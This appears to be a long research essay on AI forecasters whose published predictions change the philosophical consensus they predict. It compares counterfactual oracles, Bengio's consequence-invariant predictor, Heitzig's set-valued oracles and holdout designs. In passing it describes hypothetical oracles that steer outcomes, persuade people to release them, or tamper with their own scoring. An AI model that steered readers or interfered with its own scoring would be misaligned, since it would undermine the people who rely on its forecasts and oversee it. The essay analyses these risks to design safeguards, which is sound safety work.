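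In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes make a stronger case for concern, one that applies even if training doesn't reward steering. They point out that historical data contain no examples in which the oracle's own answer affected the result, so many predictors fit the data equally well and differ only after deployment. In case B, for example, one predictor might ignore its own influence and announce 50%. Another might predict the world as it will be after publication and announce 10%, 60% or 90%. A third might look for the announcement with the best expected score and choose 100%. All three could have the same training loss, so the builder can't tell from the loss which one she has.

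Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely. They are more hopeful about myopia, where the oracle considers each prediction separately and doesn't use one to make later ones easier. They think many training procedures may produce myopia by default, but they don't know how to ensure it. They offer arguments rather than experiments, and their argument that blindness is unlikely seems weaker to me. A predictor needs extra machinery to take its own influence into account, and training on fixed historical data never rewards this. However, a large language model may already have some of that machinery from training on text about bank runs and election polls.

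Hiding a model's own existence from it may not be enough to prevent steering. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) started a discussion of how a predictor might model itself and what could still go wrong. Suppose a model has no concept of itself and only has information that philosophers trust some forecaster whose predictions nearly always come true. Asked to describe philosophy up to 2046, it drafts a history in which this forecaster announces 50%. In case B the chance would then fall to 47.8%, which doesn't fit the forecaster's record, so the model revises the announcement and then the history until the two agree. It ends at 10% or 90%, although it wasn't aiming for either and had no information that its readers would treat its answer as the forecast.

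A builder can test for some of these differences before release by asking the model the same question twice, saying once that nobody will see the answer before 2046 and once that every philosopher will see it. A consequence-blind model should give the same answer both times. The test is most informative on questions where opinion might tip, because in case A a blind predictor and one that looks for a self-consistent forecast both give 30%, and the test can't distinguish them. Identical answers would be some evidence that the model is consequence-blind, but not proof, since it may not treat what the prompt says about its readers as true.

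### Training that ignores consequences

The Scientist AI programme, led by Yoshua Bengio, aims to build a predictor with no stake in the effects of its predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of initial beliefs (the prior) and a fixed body of data. They call the training *consequence-invariant* because the training objective, the parameter updates and the choice between saved versions may not reward a predictor for what happens after people see its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on live results, as well as the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied if predictors are compared by errors measured after deployment.

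They also state the idea mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future coin toss. If J(Q) is the training loss of a predictor Q, and σQ is the same predictor with the futures relabelled, the condition is

J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ.

A loss that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would change under the swap and so violate the condition. The exact Bayesian posterior satisfies its own version of the condition, because relabelling futures that the prior treats alike doesn't change its answers.

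This symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down at random, and the published forecast affects the direction. The symmetry prevents a predictor from driving the number towards a target on one side, but not towards zero, which is its own mirror image. By the same reasoning, it would allow a predictor to push the number further in whichever direction it already leaned, which is how a consensus forecaster turns an open question into a settled one. Their design excludes this behaviour by banning the use of live results and by using a training target that depends only on the prior and the data.

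Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if it reports its probabilities without adjusting them to influence anyone, even if those probabilities are wrong. To keep it from imitating what people write, the builders would label most text as a record that someone made a claim. The predictor would then estimate separately whether the claim is true. This approach suits the 2046 question, which will have a definite answer. Estimating whether T is true is harder, and they don't guarantee that their system would find the moral truth.

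They don't report a trained system, and they describe the labelling step only as a set of requirements. Their safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the limit depends on two quantities that can't be computed directly. The theorem is also aimed at harms that require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot's safety filter has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. But in case B, one widely read forecast can tip opinion, so the rarity of coordinated errors gives little protection.

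The honesty argument also depends on assumptions about the data, including that a predictor's published answers can't have influenced the data it learned from. Even if this is true of each training run, a predictor's answers can still influence the predictors trained after it, because Bengio and colleagues let later results into the data for the next predictor. If the builders publish each predictor's answer in case B without accounting for its effect, the series amounts to repeated refitting, and the answers can drift from 50% to 10%.

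Their design tries to prevent this by having the predictor estimate what would happen if a given forecast were announced. A separate program then looks for a forecast that would stay correct and, if there are several, chooses among them by written rules that people can audit. It might choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In case B it would have to choose among 10%, 60% and 90%, and choosing by risk of harm wouldn't show whether philosophers ought to accept T.

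Another assumption is that the causes that will operate in the future already operated in the past. That is reasonable for physics, but no generation of philosophers has yet grown up consulting AI systems that it trusts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect results and training on data from them. The pilot study for measuring α would provide such data, but over two or three years rather than twenty.

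Bengio and colleagues also expect the predictor to explain many people's claims by a shared underlying fact, which is sensible when those people reached their views separately. Suppose each independent endorsement of T multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5. Ten essays that endorse T independently would then raise a 50% probability to 98%. But if all ten repeat one popular assistant's answer, they count as a single endorsement, and the probability should rise only to 60%. The proposed labels record an essay's author, date and place of publication, so they would not reveal the assistant's part in an essay published under a philosopher's name. The predictor could still allow for that influence if it had evidence of how widely philosophers used the assistant and whether it tended to argue for or against T. A builder would need to collect this evidence while the essays are being written.

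## Scoring only forecasts that nobody has read

Training on old surveys doesn't reward steering, but a builder will eventually run out of them, and new surveys record the opinions of philosophers who may have read her forecasts. She can still keep some forecasts secret, so that they can't influence the results they are scored against. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turns this idea into a procedure for a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a score only when nobody sees its answer.

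### How withholding removes the gain from steering

For the 2046 question, the forecaster gives a probability p, and the builder switches the forecaster off before anyone reads p. A random draw then withholds p with a small probability, say 10%. A withheld p goes to a simple program, which scores it with a proper scoring rule after the survey. If p is not withheld, philosophers can read it, and the forecaster's reward is zero whatever they later think of T.

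Let I be 1 if the draw withholds the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F the survey outcome and S the score. The reward is then

R = I × S(F, p).

The forecaster can't affect I, so its best choice is the p with the highest expected score when I = 1. Nobody reads p in those cases, so p can't change F, and the forecaster again scores best by answering honestly. The honest answer is the unread baseline, E(F | I = 1), which is the chance of a yes if nobody reads the forecast.

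The table compares the expected Brier losses of honest and steering announcements in the two cases used so far, with α = 0.3 in case A.

| Announcement | Loss when scored after publication | Loss when scored after withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, honest 30% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Case A, steering 15% | 0.201 | 0.233 |
| Case B, honest 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Case B, steering 100% | 0.050 | 0.500 |

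Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the procedure for something much more dangerous than an opinion forecaster. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one answer would persuade people to release it, and that it would get the maximum reward once released. Under ordinary scoring, it would give such an answer. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by doing so, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer.

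The forecaster must not be able to influence the draw that decides which answers are withheld. Published answers score zero, so if withheld answers can only lose points for errors, the forecaster would score best if every answer were published. If withheld answers always earn points, it would score best if every answer were withheld.

The builder also has to ignore the results for the forecasts she publishes, although they will outnumber the unread ones nine to one. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* describes this as a split between "training" episodes, where nobody sees the answer, and "use" episodes, where people read it and the system learns nothing. If she also refits the model to the published forecasts' results, she is back to repeated refitting, which makes the forecast in case B drift to 10% or 90%.

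Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the procedure on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error on withheld forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because publishing a forecast that would have been correct if unread raised the company's profit to 30% above the forecast. For the company that would have made 6, only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, and this training never pushes the network towards that forecast.

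### From reward functions to language models

Developers usually train language models to predict text, with no explicit reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a predictor that receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the builder withholds a prediction, she adds a marker to the record. Afterwards she always asks for the best prediction given that the marker is present, even when she intends to publish the answer.

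The marker also lets her measure how far publishing a prediction could change the answer. She can ask for one prediction with the marker and one without it, then compare them. In case B the model might answer 50% with the marker and 10% without it. But a small difference doesn't prove that readers are hard to influence. In case A both answers are 30%, even though readers would move part of the way toward any other published number.

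*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai 2019) restates the design in machine-learning terms. The builder trains on correct answers that the model had no part in producing, never stops training, and picks the training questions at random after the model has answered. Random selection matters most for a consensus forecaster. If the builder instead withheld only the model's answers to thousands of dull extra questions and published its answers to all the interesting ones, the model could learn to treat dull questions differently, and its good behaviour on them would be no guide to its behaviour on the 2046 question.

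Dai also lists problems that withholding doesn't solve. The scoring program and the survey are part of the same world as the oracle, so a capable enough oracle might find a way to interfere with them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the discussion that ordinary parameter updates don't push a model towards such interference. Dai accepted this but concluded that training would have to produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that tries to match the right answer but ignores any way of changing it. He also worries that a hostile party could gain control of the scoring, and that an oracle which foresees this might give answers that suit that party. A less hostile version is quite possible over twenty years, since a new owner could change the 2046 survey's wording or its list of respondents.

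### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, publishes every answer but can choose only from a short list that the builder considers harmless. The idea is that a long message could contain a manipulative argument, while "yes" or "no" almost certainly can't.

Restricting an oracle to a few possible answers limits how it can influence people but leaves the incentive to do so. Suppose the forecaster can announce only 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the builder scores it on what happens after publication. In case A with α = 0.3, it scores best by announcing 10%, with a loss of 0.202 against 0.210 for the honest 30%. In case B, 10% and 90% tie for the best score, and the forecaster's choice between them determines whether T becomes the consensus.

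Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this and recommend such an oracle only for certain questions. The safest are those where publication doesn't affect the outcome, or where the best answer if nobody reads it is still the best answer if people do, which they call "top answer preserving". The worst are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Suppose the list has only two entries, "T will win" and "T will lose", and readers treat them as forecasts of 100% and 0%. In case A, "T will lose" is the better answer with or without readers. In case B, publishing either answer makes it more than 90% likely to come true. A two-entry list is therefore safe for questions whose answer most people could already guess and unsafe for open questions.

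Several harmless messages can also combine into a harmful one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, two oracles, each limited to 5 bits (32 possible messages), could together produce a dangerous 10-bit message. They advise the builder to score each answer before asking for the next. The builder of a consensus forecaster can't do this when every answer takes twenty years to score. Readers can then combine 200 bare percentages, published together, into a story about where philosophy is going.

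Publishing a short list of numbers without essays is still a useful addition to withholding some forecasts. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's arguments changed people's views much more than consensus figures did, so leaving out the essays reduces the influence of the 90% of forecasts that people read.

### Twenty scores in twenty years

Suppose a builder has 200 survey questions, withholds each forecast with a probability of 10%, and scores only the withheld ones, about 20 in all. If the forecaster correctly gives a typical question a 70% chance, its expected loss is 0.21, and the loss on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The standard error of the average loss would be 0.013 with all 200 scores, but it is 0.041 with 20. A forecaster that always answers 50% has a loss of exactly 0.25, so 20 scores can barely distinguish it from a good one. Withholding half the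 forecasts would reduce the standard error to 0.018, but readers would get only about 100 forecasts.

These figures are also optimistic, because a published forecast about free will can spoil a withheld one about moral responsibility. To prevent this, she would have to withhold whole families of related theses. If the 200 questions fall into 20 families of 10, she would withhold about two families, which would give her very little evidence.

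Doctors who use risk scores face a similar trade-off. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors may give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a score updated using their outcomes will underestimate the danger. The researchers propose withholding the score from a random group, treating those women according to best practice, and using their outcomes to fit the next version. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total loss from this approach need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of size N, so a population 1,000 times larger loses about 100 times as much.

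Withholding forecasts is ethically easier in philosophy than in medicine, since nobody falls ill for lack of a forecast about T. It is much harder statistically. A health service has many thousands of patients, and one woman's aspirin doesn't change another's blood pressure, whereas philosophy has far fewer theses, and opinion about one can affect opinion about others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also warn that patients who received a score but no treatment can't stand in for the group without scores. Likewise, a builder shouldn't count published forecasts that seem to have attracted no attention as withheld, because theses that nobody reads about probably differ from the rest.

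Some methods avoid withholding forecasts altogether. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the oracle's answer goes unread only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. A builder could also ask a predictor of the kind that Bengio and colleagues propose what would happen if she published nothing. She would not have to withhold any forecasts, but she would then have no results from unread ones to check the answers against. This check is most valuable when readers react strongly and the model has to estimate opinion under conditions that no longer exist.

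### Sealed forecasts

The simplest practical approach is a *sealed forecast*, which the builder records in advance and shows to nobody until the question resolves. So that she can prove later that she didn't alter it, she saves the forecast in a file with some random characters, runs a standard program that turns the file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. In 2046 she releases the file, and anyone can check that it produces the same fingerprint. Without the random characters, a reader could compute the fingerprints of all 101 whole percentages and see which one matches.

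She should also announce which forecasts she will withhold, and that she chose this tenth at random. Otherwise philosophers may infer from her silence about T that the forecast was embarrassing, and that inference could influence them as a published forecast would.

A sealed forecast is good evidence of skill, because the forecaster can't have got its score by persuading anyone with its answer. But it can't help anyone who wants to know now where opinion on T is heading. Sealing also hides only the number, so the builder would still have to check what any popular assistant based on the same model tells students about T.

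She gets scores sooner if she begins with surveys two or three years away. Those scores are a weaker guide to how well a model forecasts 2046, because a model can do well on them by predicting no change. But a company that replaces its models every few months can at least use them.

### Other forecasters are still in public

Withholding a forecast keeps philosophers from reading its prediction only if nobody else publishes a similar one. Suppose five companies train counterfactual oracles on the same journals and get similar forecasts, and each company withholds a random 10% of its own. When one company withholds its forecast about T, the chance that the other four have all withheld theirs is 1 in 10,000. The survey used to score the withheld forecast will therefore almost always poll philosophers who have read several similar ones.

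None of the five models has a reason to steer, since its own withheld answer can't affect its score, but they can still go wrong together. If readers in case B follow the average of the public forecasts, and each company starts by announcing 50%, the questions with withheld forecasts will resolve yes 47.8% of the time on average. Each model learns to forecast 47.8% on similar questions, and as this repeats, the forecasts drift towards 10%. Each company has followed the procedure correctly, but together they have repeatedly refitted their models to one another's influence.

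Companies can solve this by all using the same public random number, such as a lottery result, so that they withhold forecasts on the same theses. This works only if every influential forecaster joins, and a prediction market or a famous philosopher with a newspaper column probably won't.

Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated part of this problem. They say that a builder who withholds one oracle's answer must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. For the 2046 question, a company would have to keep its later models from publishing on T for twenty years, through dozens of new versions and perhaps several changes of management.

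### The unread world and the reader's world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that counterfactual answers describe the wrong world. Someone who asks an oracle a question knows that she will read the answer, so she knows the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer doesn't describe her situation. Heitzig would rather have the oracle describe the world in which people read its answer, and report a set of values instead of a single one.

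How serious this objection is depends on why someone wants the forecast. A university deciding whether to hire defenders of T needs the chance that philosophers will accept T when the forecast is public, so Heitzig is right in that case. But someone who wants to use later agreement as evidence about T needs to know what philosophers would conclude if they hadn't learned from a forecast which side was winning. The unread baseline is much closer to what that person needs.

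Publishing the sealed answer introduces no error in case A. In case B the sealed answer is 50%, and publishing it brings the real chance to 47.8%, an error of about two points. In the variant of case A where philosophers expected an even contest, announcing 30% counts against T and brings the real chance to 24%, an error of six points. Errors of this size are tolerable for most purposes. The larger danger in case B is the slide to 10% that begins when a builder keeps correcting her published figure. A counterfactual oracle avoids this slide if its training results really come from forecasts that nobody read, because each new answer again describes the world without the forecast.

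She could reduce confusion by labelling the number "50% if nobody had read this". We don't know how philosophers would react to such a label. Some would probably discount it, and others would read only the number.

### Predicting a panel kept away from AI

A builder could let everyone read the forecasts except a small group of people. She would recruit, say, 300 philosophers, keep them away from AI, and train the forecaster to predict what they will think of T after ten years. If the isolation held, publishing the forecasts couldn't influence the group's opinion.

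Isolating the members completely from AI would be extremely demanding. They would have to give up chatbots, web searches that return AI summaries, recent papers that an AI helped to write, and most conversations with colleagues and students who use these tools. They also couldn't follow news about which theses the forecaster favoured. At $100,000 a year each, their salaries alone would cost $300 million. Keeping them away only from forecasts about T would be far easier, but everyday assistants would still influence them.

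Christiano, in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, considers something similar on a larger scale. He wants people to be able to work out what they value without the results depending on who is winning economic or political contests. He suggests, among other things, that groups split up and deliberate separately, possibly for a decade or more, even a generation, though he concedes that this much time may not be realistic.

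Dai replied to Christiano that people may reason well only because bad reasoners lose out to competitors. He thinks beliefs serve partly as signals, and that without correction, standards of reasoning could drift as fashions in clothes do. Dai guesses that, over humanity's very long future, bad deliberation could destroy well over half of the value that might have existed. Christiano guesses the loss is nearer 20%, split evenly between failures that today's wisest people could avoid and harder ones. A panel of 300 is more exposed to drift than humanity is, since a few confident members could set its standards with no rival department to object. The panel would also miss new findings in physics about time and in neuroscience about the mind, unless somebody screened the new papers for AI influence, and the screeners would then have considerable influence themselves.

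The panel may be unrepresentative from the start. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that a risk score trained on patients who volunteered to go without one may be inaccurate for everybody else. Philosophers who volunteer to go ten years without AI are likely to be unusually suspicious of it. Their views on whether a machine could be conscious might differ from the profession's by more than any forecast would have changed them. Inviting people at random helps only if most of them accept, and few would.

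Some evidence suggests that isolation would change less than one might expect. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* compares people who discussed a policy issue with an AI and people who did so in a deliberative poll, where ordinary citizens meet to talk an issue through. Across topics, the two groups' views tended to shift in the same direction, while the control group's did not show this pattern. If philosophers behave similarly, an isolated panel and a profession that uses AI may move the same way on T. But the participants were members of the public discussing policy, and two groups can move in the same direction by very different amounts.

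Even a competent and representative panel might not hold the views the builder wants to predict. If AI systems find good new arguments about T, a panel that never hears them will be worse informed than philosophers outside it. The panel's agreement shows what people conclude without AI. That is valuable to someone who worries that AI will steer opinion, but less valuable to someone who wants the best available judgement on T.

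A smaller panel combined with random withholding is more practical. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, which covers a competition for good questions to ask an oracle, reports that the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles used them to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have produced. A builder could ask her forecaster what share of 30 randomly chosen philosophers would accept T after spending a month on it without AI. She would withhold the forecasts for about 20 of her 200 theses, chosen at random, and pay 30 philosophers to do the work for each. She would publish the other 180 forecasts. At $10,000 per person, the panels would cost about $6 million, and the scores would arrive within months instead of decades. With 30 people, the margin of error on the share who accept T is about 18 points, so she would learn little from any single panel and would have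 to rely on the average over all of them. The philosophers' judgments could also reflect what they had already learned about T from AI assistants.

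## Publishing forecasts that stay true once read

Withholding a forecast protects its score, but a university deciding whether to hire defenders of T needs to read the forecast. It also wants to be influenced, since a forecast that could never change its decision would waste money. Heitzig argues that influence doesn't need fixing, because people consult an oracle in order to be moved by its answer, and he worries instead about letting the oracle choose.

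In case B, where opinion tips, a forecaster that gives only accurate answers still has to choose between 10%, 60% and 90%, and that choice decides whether T is likely to become the consensus. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom, for example because it had come to prefer worlds that are easier to predict. In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one participant similarly guesses that a question with only one self-consistent forecast is probably safer. If this is right, a forecaster can have any number of readers as long as only one forecast would be accurate.

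### A range that survives being read

Heitzig's solution is to publish a set of probabilities instead of a single one, but it is hard to say when such a set is correct. Checking only that the set contains the real probability after people have read it is too weak a test, because "anything from 0% to 100%" always passes. In case B, 10% alone and 90% alone also pass, so the forecaster again has to choose between them.

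He therefore asks for more. Readers may narrow a set, perhaps by settling on its middle or its lowest value, and then act as if that had been the forecast. Let f(C) be the real probability when readers act on the set C. Heitzig calls C *strongly self-consistent* if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

This means every way of narrowing the set leads to a probability inside it, and every probability in the set results from some way of narrowing it. The empty set counts as a narrowing. It represents a refusal to answer, so it produces the unread baseline.

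The oracle then reports the smallest set with this property. Enlarging a set allows more narrowings, so it can add outcomes but never remove them. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that any rule that behaves this way has a smallest solution, so the oracle always has a set to report. The proof doesn't require the response function to be continuous, an assumption that was the weak point of Simon's 1954 argument.

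The builder can find the set by starting with no values and adding each one she has to include. In case B, T has a 50% chance if readers get no forecast, so the set must include 50%. Readers could then settle on 50%, which would lower the chance to 47.8%, so the set must include that too. Settling on 47.8% gives 45.0%, and the values keep falling towards 10%, where the process stops because settling on 10% gives a 10% chance. If the builder allows only unbroken ranges, she fills the gaps and publishes "10% to 50%".

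Heitzig proves that, under two conditions, the answer is a range from the unread baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and correcting repeatedly. First, raising a single announced number must never lower the real chance or make it jump. Second, announcing a range must never move opinion beyond where announcing its individual values would.

The table applies the definition to the response functions used so far, including two that break the first condition. It assumes that ranges don't shift opinion more than single values do.

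| Readers | Unread baseline | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, any α below 1 | 30% | 30% only |
| Case A, α = 0.3, readers expected an even contest | 30% | 21.4% to 30% |
| Case A, α = −0.4, readers expected an even contest | 30% | 30% to 38% |
| Case B | 50% | 10% to 50% |
| Backlash when a forecast reaches 50% | 50% | 30% to 70% |

The last row is the example in which no single forecast could come true, but a range can still be right. The width of the range also shows how much the outcome depends on readers' reactions, which a single number would not.

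The rule treats T and its opposite alike. If the builder had asked whether most respondents will *not* accept T, the range would be 50% to 90%, which describes the same futures. But the exponential scoring rule that Oesterheld and colleagues found favours whichever answer the builder calls "yes".

### The founder and her investors

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. Without a forecast, the chance of success is 40%. Forecasts of 10%, 80% or 90% would each be accurate once read, though the 80% would be unstable. Heitzig also supposes that vague answers unsettle people, so a forecast with a wide range moves the chance back towards 40%.

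The smallest set here runs from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points such as 27%, 31% and 40%. It has gaps because a vague forecast moves the outcome further than any single value in a narrow range would, which breaks the second condition. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, it reports 10% to 40%. Either way, the founder never learns that 80% and 90% were possible, because someone who starts at 40% and keeps correcting drifts down to 10%.

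For this reason Heitzig offers a wider variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For both the startup and case B, it runs from 10% to 90%. He leaves open which version is better. The narrow one gives as much information as possible about where opinion would drift, while the wide one shows that the outcome depends on the readers. I would give philosophers the wide one, since people deciding what to believe about T ought to know that their reaction to the forecast could determine where opinion ends up.

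Heitzig explains why a range from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast can become false once people read it. If the baseline in case B were 55%, the nearest stable forecast would be 90%, so the range would be 55% to 90%. But readers who settled on 55% would bring the chance down to 53.9%, outside the published range.

### What the builder has to know first

The construction leaves the oracle no choice of forecast, but its builder still has to learn f. She needs it for forecasts that nobody has ever published, and she will observe an outcome only for the one she publishes. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Even in whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible ranges, but under the conditions of his theorem she needs only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers. She would still have to test whether ranges behave as the theorem assumes, for example by showing some groups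 in her pilot a range and others a single figure from inside it.

In case B, the forecast stays true under one likely reaction. Philosophers who see "10% to 50%" may conclude that the AI can't predict the outcome and ignore the forecast. T's chance then stays at 50%, which is within the range.

The baseline, T's unread chance, matters more. If it is 58%, the narrow version's range is 10% to 58%, but if it is 62%, the range is 62% to 90%. No survey of today's philosophers will fix a probability about 2046 to within four points, so near the tipping point the narrow version can give the wrong one of these two ranges. The wide version is less exposed to this error because its range is 10% to 90% in both cases.

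A range is also a poor training target. The 2046 survey will produce a yes or a no, and we couldn't tell from either result whether the real chance was between 10% and 50%. With hundreds of similar questions, the builder could check whether the answer was yes 10% to 50% of the time, but a careless forecaster would pass that check as easily as a good one. Rewarding the model for any range that contains the truth would teach it to answer "0% to 100%".

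Heitzig avoids this by training on single numbers. An internal model predicts the chance of a yes for each forecast that might be published, and a separate search program uses those predictions to find the range. The builder scores the internal model with the logarithmic rule against what happened after the forecast she published. The search must not pass any training signal back to the model, because the model could learn to influence which forecast gets published. Keeping whichever version of the model scored best on live results creates the same danger, as in the selection experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

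Even a perfect range can move opinion a long way. If readers of "10% to 50%" settle on the middle, they act on a forecast of 30%, and T's real chance falls from 50% to 25%. The published range is still correct, and nobody chose this outcome. Heitzig accepts this effect because influence was his purpose. It is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to treat the survey result as evidence about T.

### Tie-breaks written in advance

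A builder who must publish one number can instead commit to a rule for picking it, as Bengio and colleagues require. The criteria they accept include the lowest predicted risk of harm, how well the predictor is calibrated on existing data, and how far a forecast would be from correct once published.

The distance criterion helps when no forecast would be exactly right. In the backlash example, the program would announce 50%, which is 20 points too high, rather than 49%, which is 21 points too low. The criterion doesn't help in case B, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all exactly right, so the builder needs another rule. The table compares several rules and assumes that readers of a range act on its midpoint.

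| Publishing rule in case B | Announcement | Real chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | none | 50% |
| Publish the unread baseline once | 50% | 47.8% |
| Self-consistent forecast closest to the baseline | 60% | 60% |
| Self-consistent forecast reached from the baseline | 10% | 10% |
| Heitzig's smallest range | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| Heitzig's wider range | 10% to 90% | 47.8% |

All these rules are neutral between T and its opposite, and any of them could be written down and audited, but T's chance ranges from 10% to 60% depending on the rule. Writing the rule down stops the model from choosing, and stops the builder from choosing after seeing which answer suits her. It doesn't change α, so readers respond to the forecast as strongly as before. Small errors around the closest forecast, 60%, also grow.

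Choosing the forecast expected to do the least harm isn't neutral. Bengio and colleagues say that people must decide what counts as harm, and that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue what we actually want. For a contested thesis T, the definition of harm would largely determine the forecast. Designers who thought T dangerous would get a forecast of 10%, while those who thought rejecting T dangerous would get 90%, and either forecast would come true once published.

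Heitzig offers his set as a tie-break that involves no such discretion, except in deciding which kinds of set to allow. But the system Bengio and colleagues describe releases a single answer, so it would first have to be adapted to release ranges. Nobody has tested either proposal on real readers.

### Several models

Another rule is to publish forecasts from several independent models, so that no single system determines the consensus. If one model forecasts 10% and another 90%, readers can see that opinion could go either way. Those who average the two act on 50%, which barely changes opinion.

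Problems arise when the models agree. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents, keeping the content the same regardless of the number of agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one issue and disagreed on the other. Several agents changed participants' opinions more than one agent did, and participants reported more pressure to go along with the group. Five agents did not shift opinions further than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position.

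This study of conversations had only about 30 people per group, and its agents always agreed with one another. Still, it suggests that five matching forecasts would have a larger α than one, even though five models trained on the same journals provide little more evidence than one. Song and colleagues also note that it is trivial to set up many agents with the same source of data. A builder with several models could publish one combined figure when they agree and show the separate figures only when they differ. That would keep the warning about tipping without the social pressure of several matching forecasts.

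### Reasons without a number

She could also publish the arguments the forecaster expects to matter and leave out the prediction. If philosophers then change their minds, they do so for reasons they can examine, and agreement reached that way is the kind that counts as evidence about T.

An experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, bears on this indirectly. They asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. Half of them saw only the verdict, without the argument for it.

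| Share who thought pushing was right | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument from ChatGPT's advice made no significant difference, although people who followed the advice rated it more plausible when it included an argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any advice that gets them out of one.

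So opposite verdicts, given without arguments, can leave two groups' moral judgements more than 50 points apart, at least for a few minutes and among people who haven't thought much about the case. That is a reason to leave the verdict out. It also suggests that publishing a number without an essay may not be harmless, though a forecast of what philosophers will think is a weaker kind of verdict than "it would be right to push him". But no group in the experiment read an argument without a verdict, so it can't show that reasons alone have a smaller effect. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that reasons alone might have a large effect, since the AI in them persuaded people by piling up checkable claims, true or not. And if an essay gives six good arguments for T and two for the opposing view, readers can roughly guess the number it leaves out.

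The rule works best if the builder publishes the strongest arguments on each side and keeps the numerical forecast sealed. She must not base the model's reward for the essay on how well the sealed forecast scores. Otherwise, a model that sealed a forecast of 90% for T could write a brilliant defence of T to move the consensus toward its forecast.

### Delayed release

The last of these rules is to publish every forecast, but only after its survey closes. Sealing them all until then makes α zero for that survey and lets the builder score all 200 questions instead of about 20, but readers see no forecasts in the meantime. The released forecasts can also influence the next survey on the same theses, so she would need to hold back any that bear on later questions for longer, or stop asking about those theses.

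The effect of a shorter delay depends on how opinion responds to forecasts. If their influence fades, as the AI's did in the persuasion experiments, the worst time to publish is the month before the survey, and a forecast released years earlier does little damage. If an initial shift in opinion instead grows over time, early release is worse, because hiring and teaching have longer to build on that shift. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the fading after a single conversation, so I'd put little weight on it for philosophers, who will hear about the forecast repeatedly at conferences.

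### Choosing the forecast with the best consequences

All of these rules are meant to keep forecasters from choosing the future of philosophy when they choose a forecast. A forecaster could instead make that choice openly. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, start from school early warning systems like Wisconsin's. When a school acts on a warning and the pupil graduates, the forecast looks wrong even though it did what the school wanted. Judging such a system by accuracy alone would ignore whether it helps pupils graduate.

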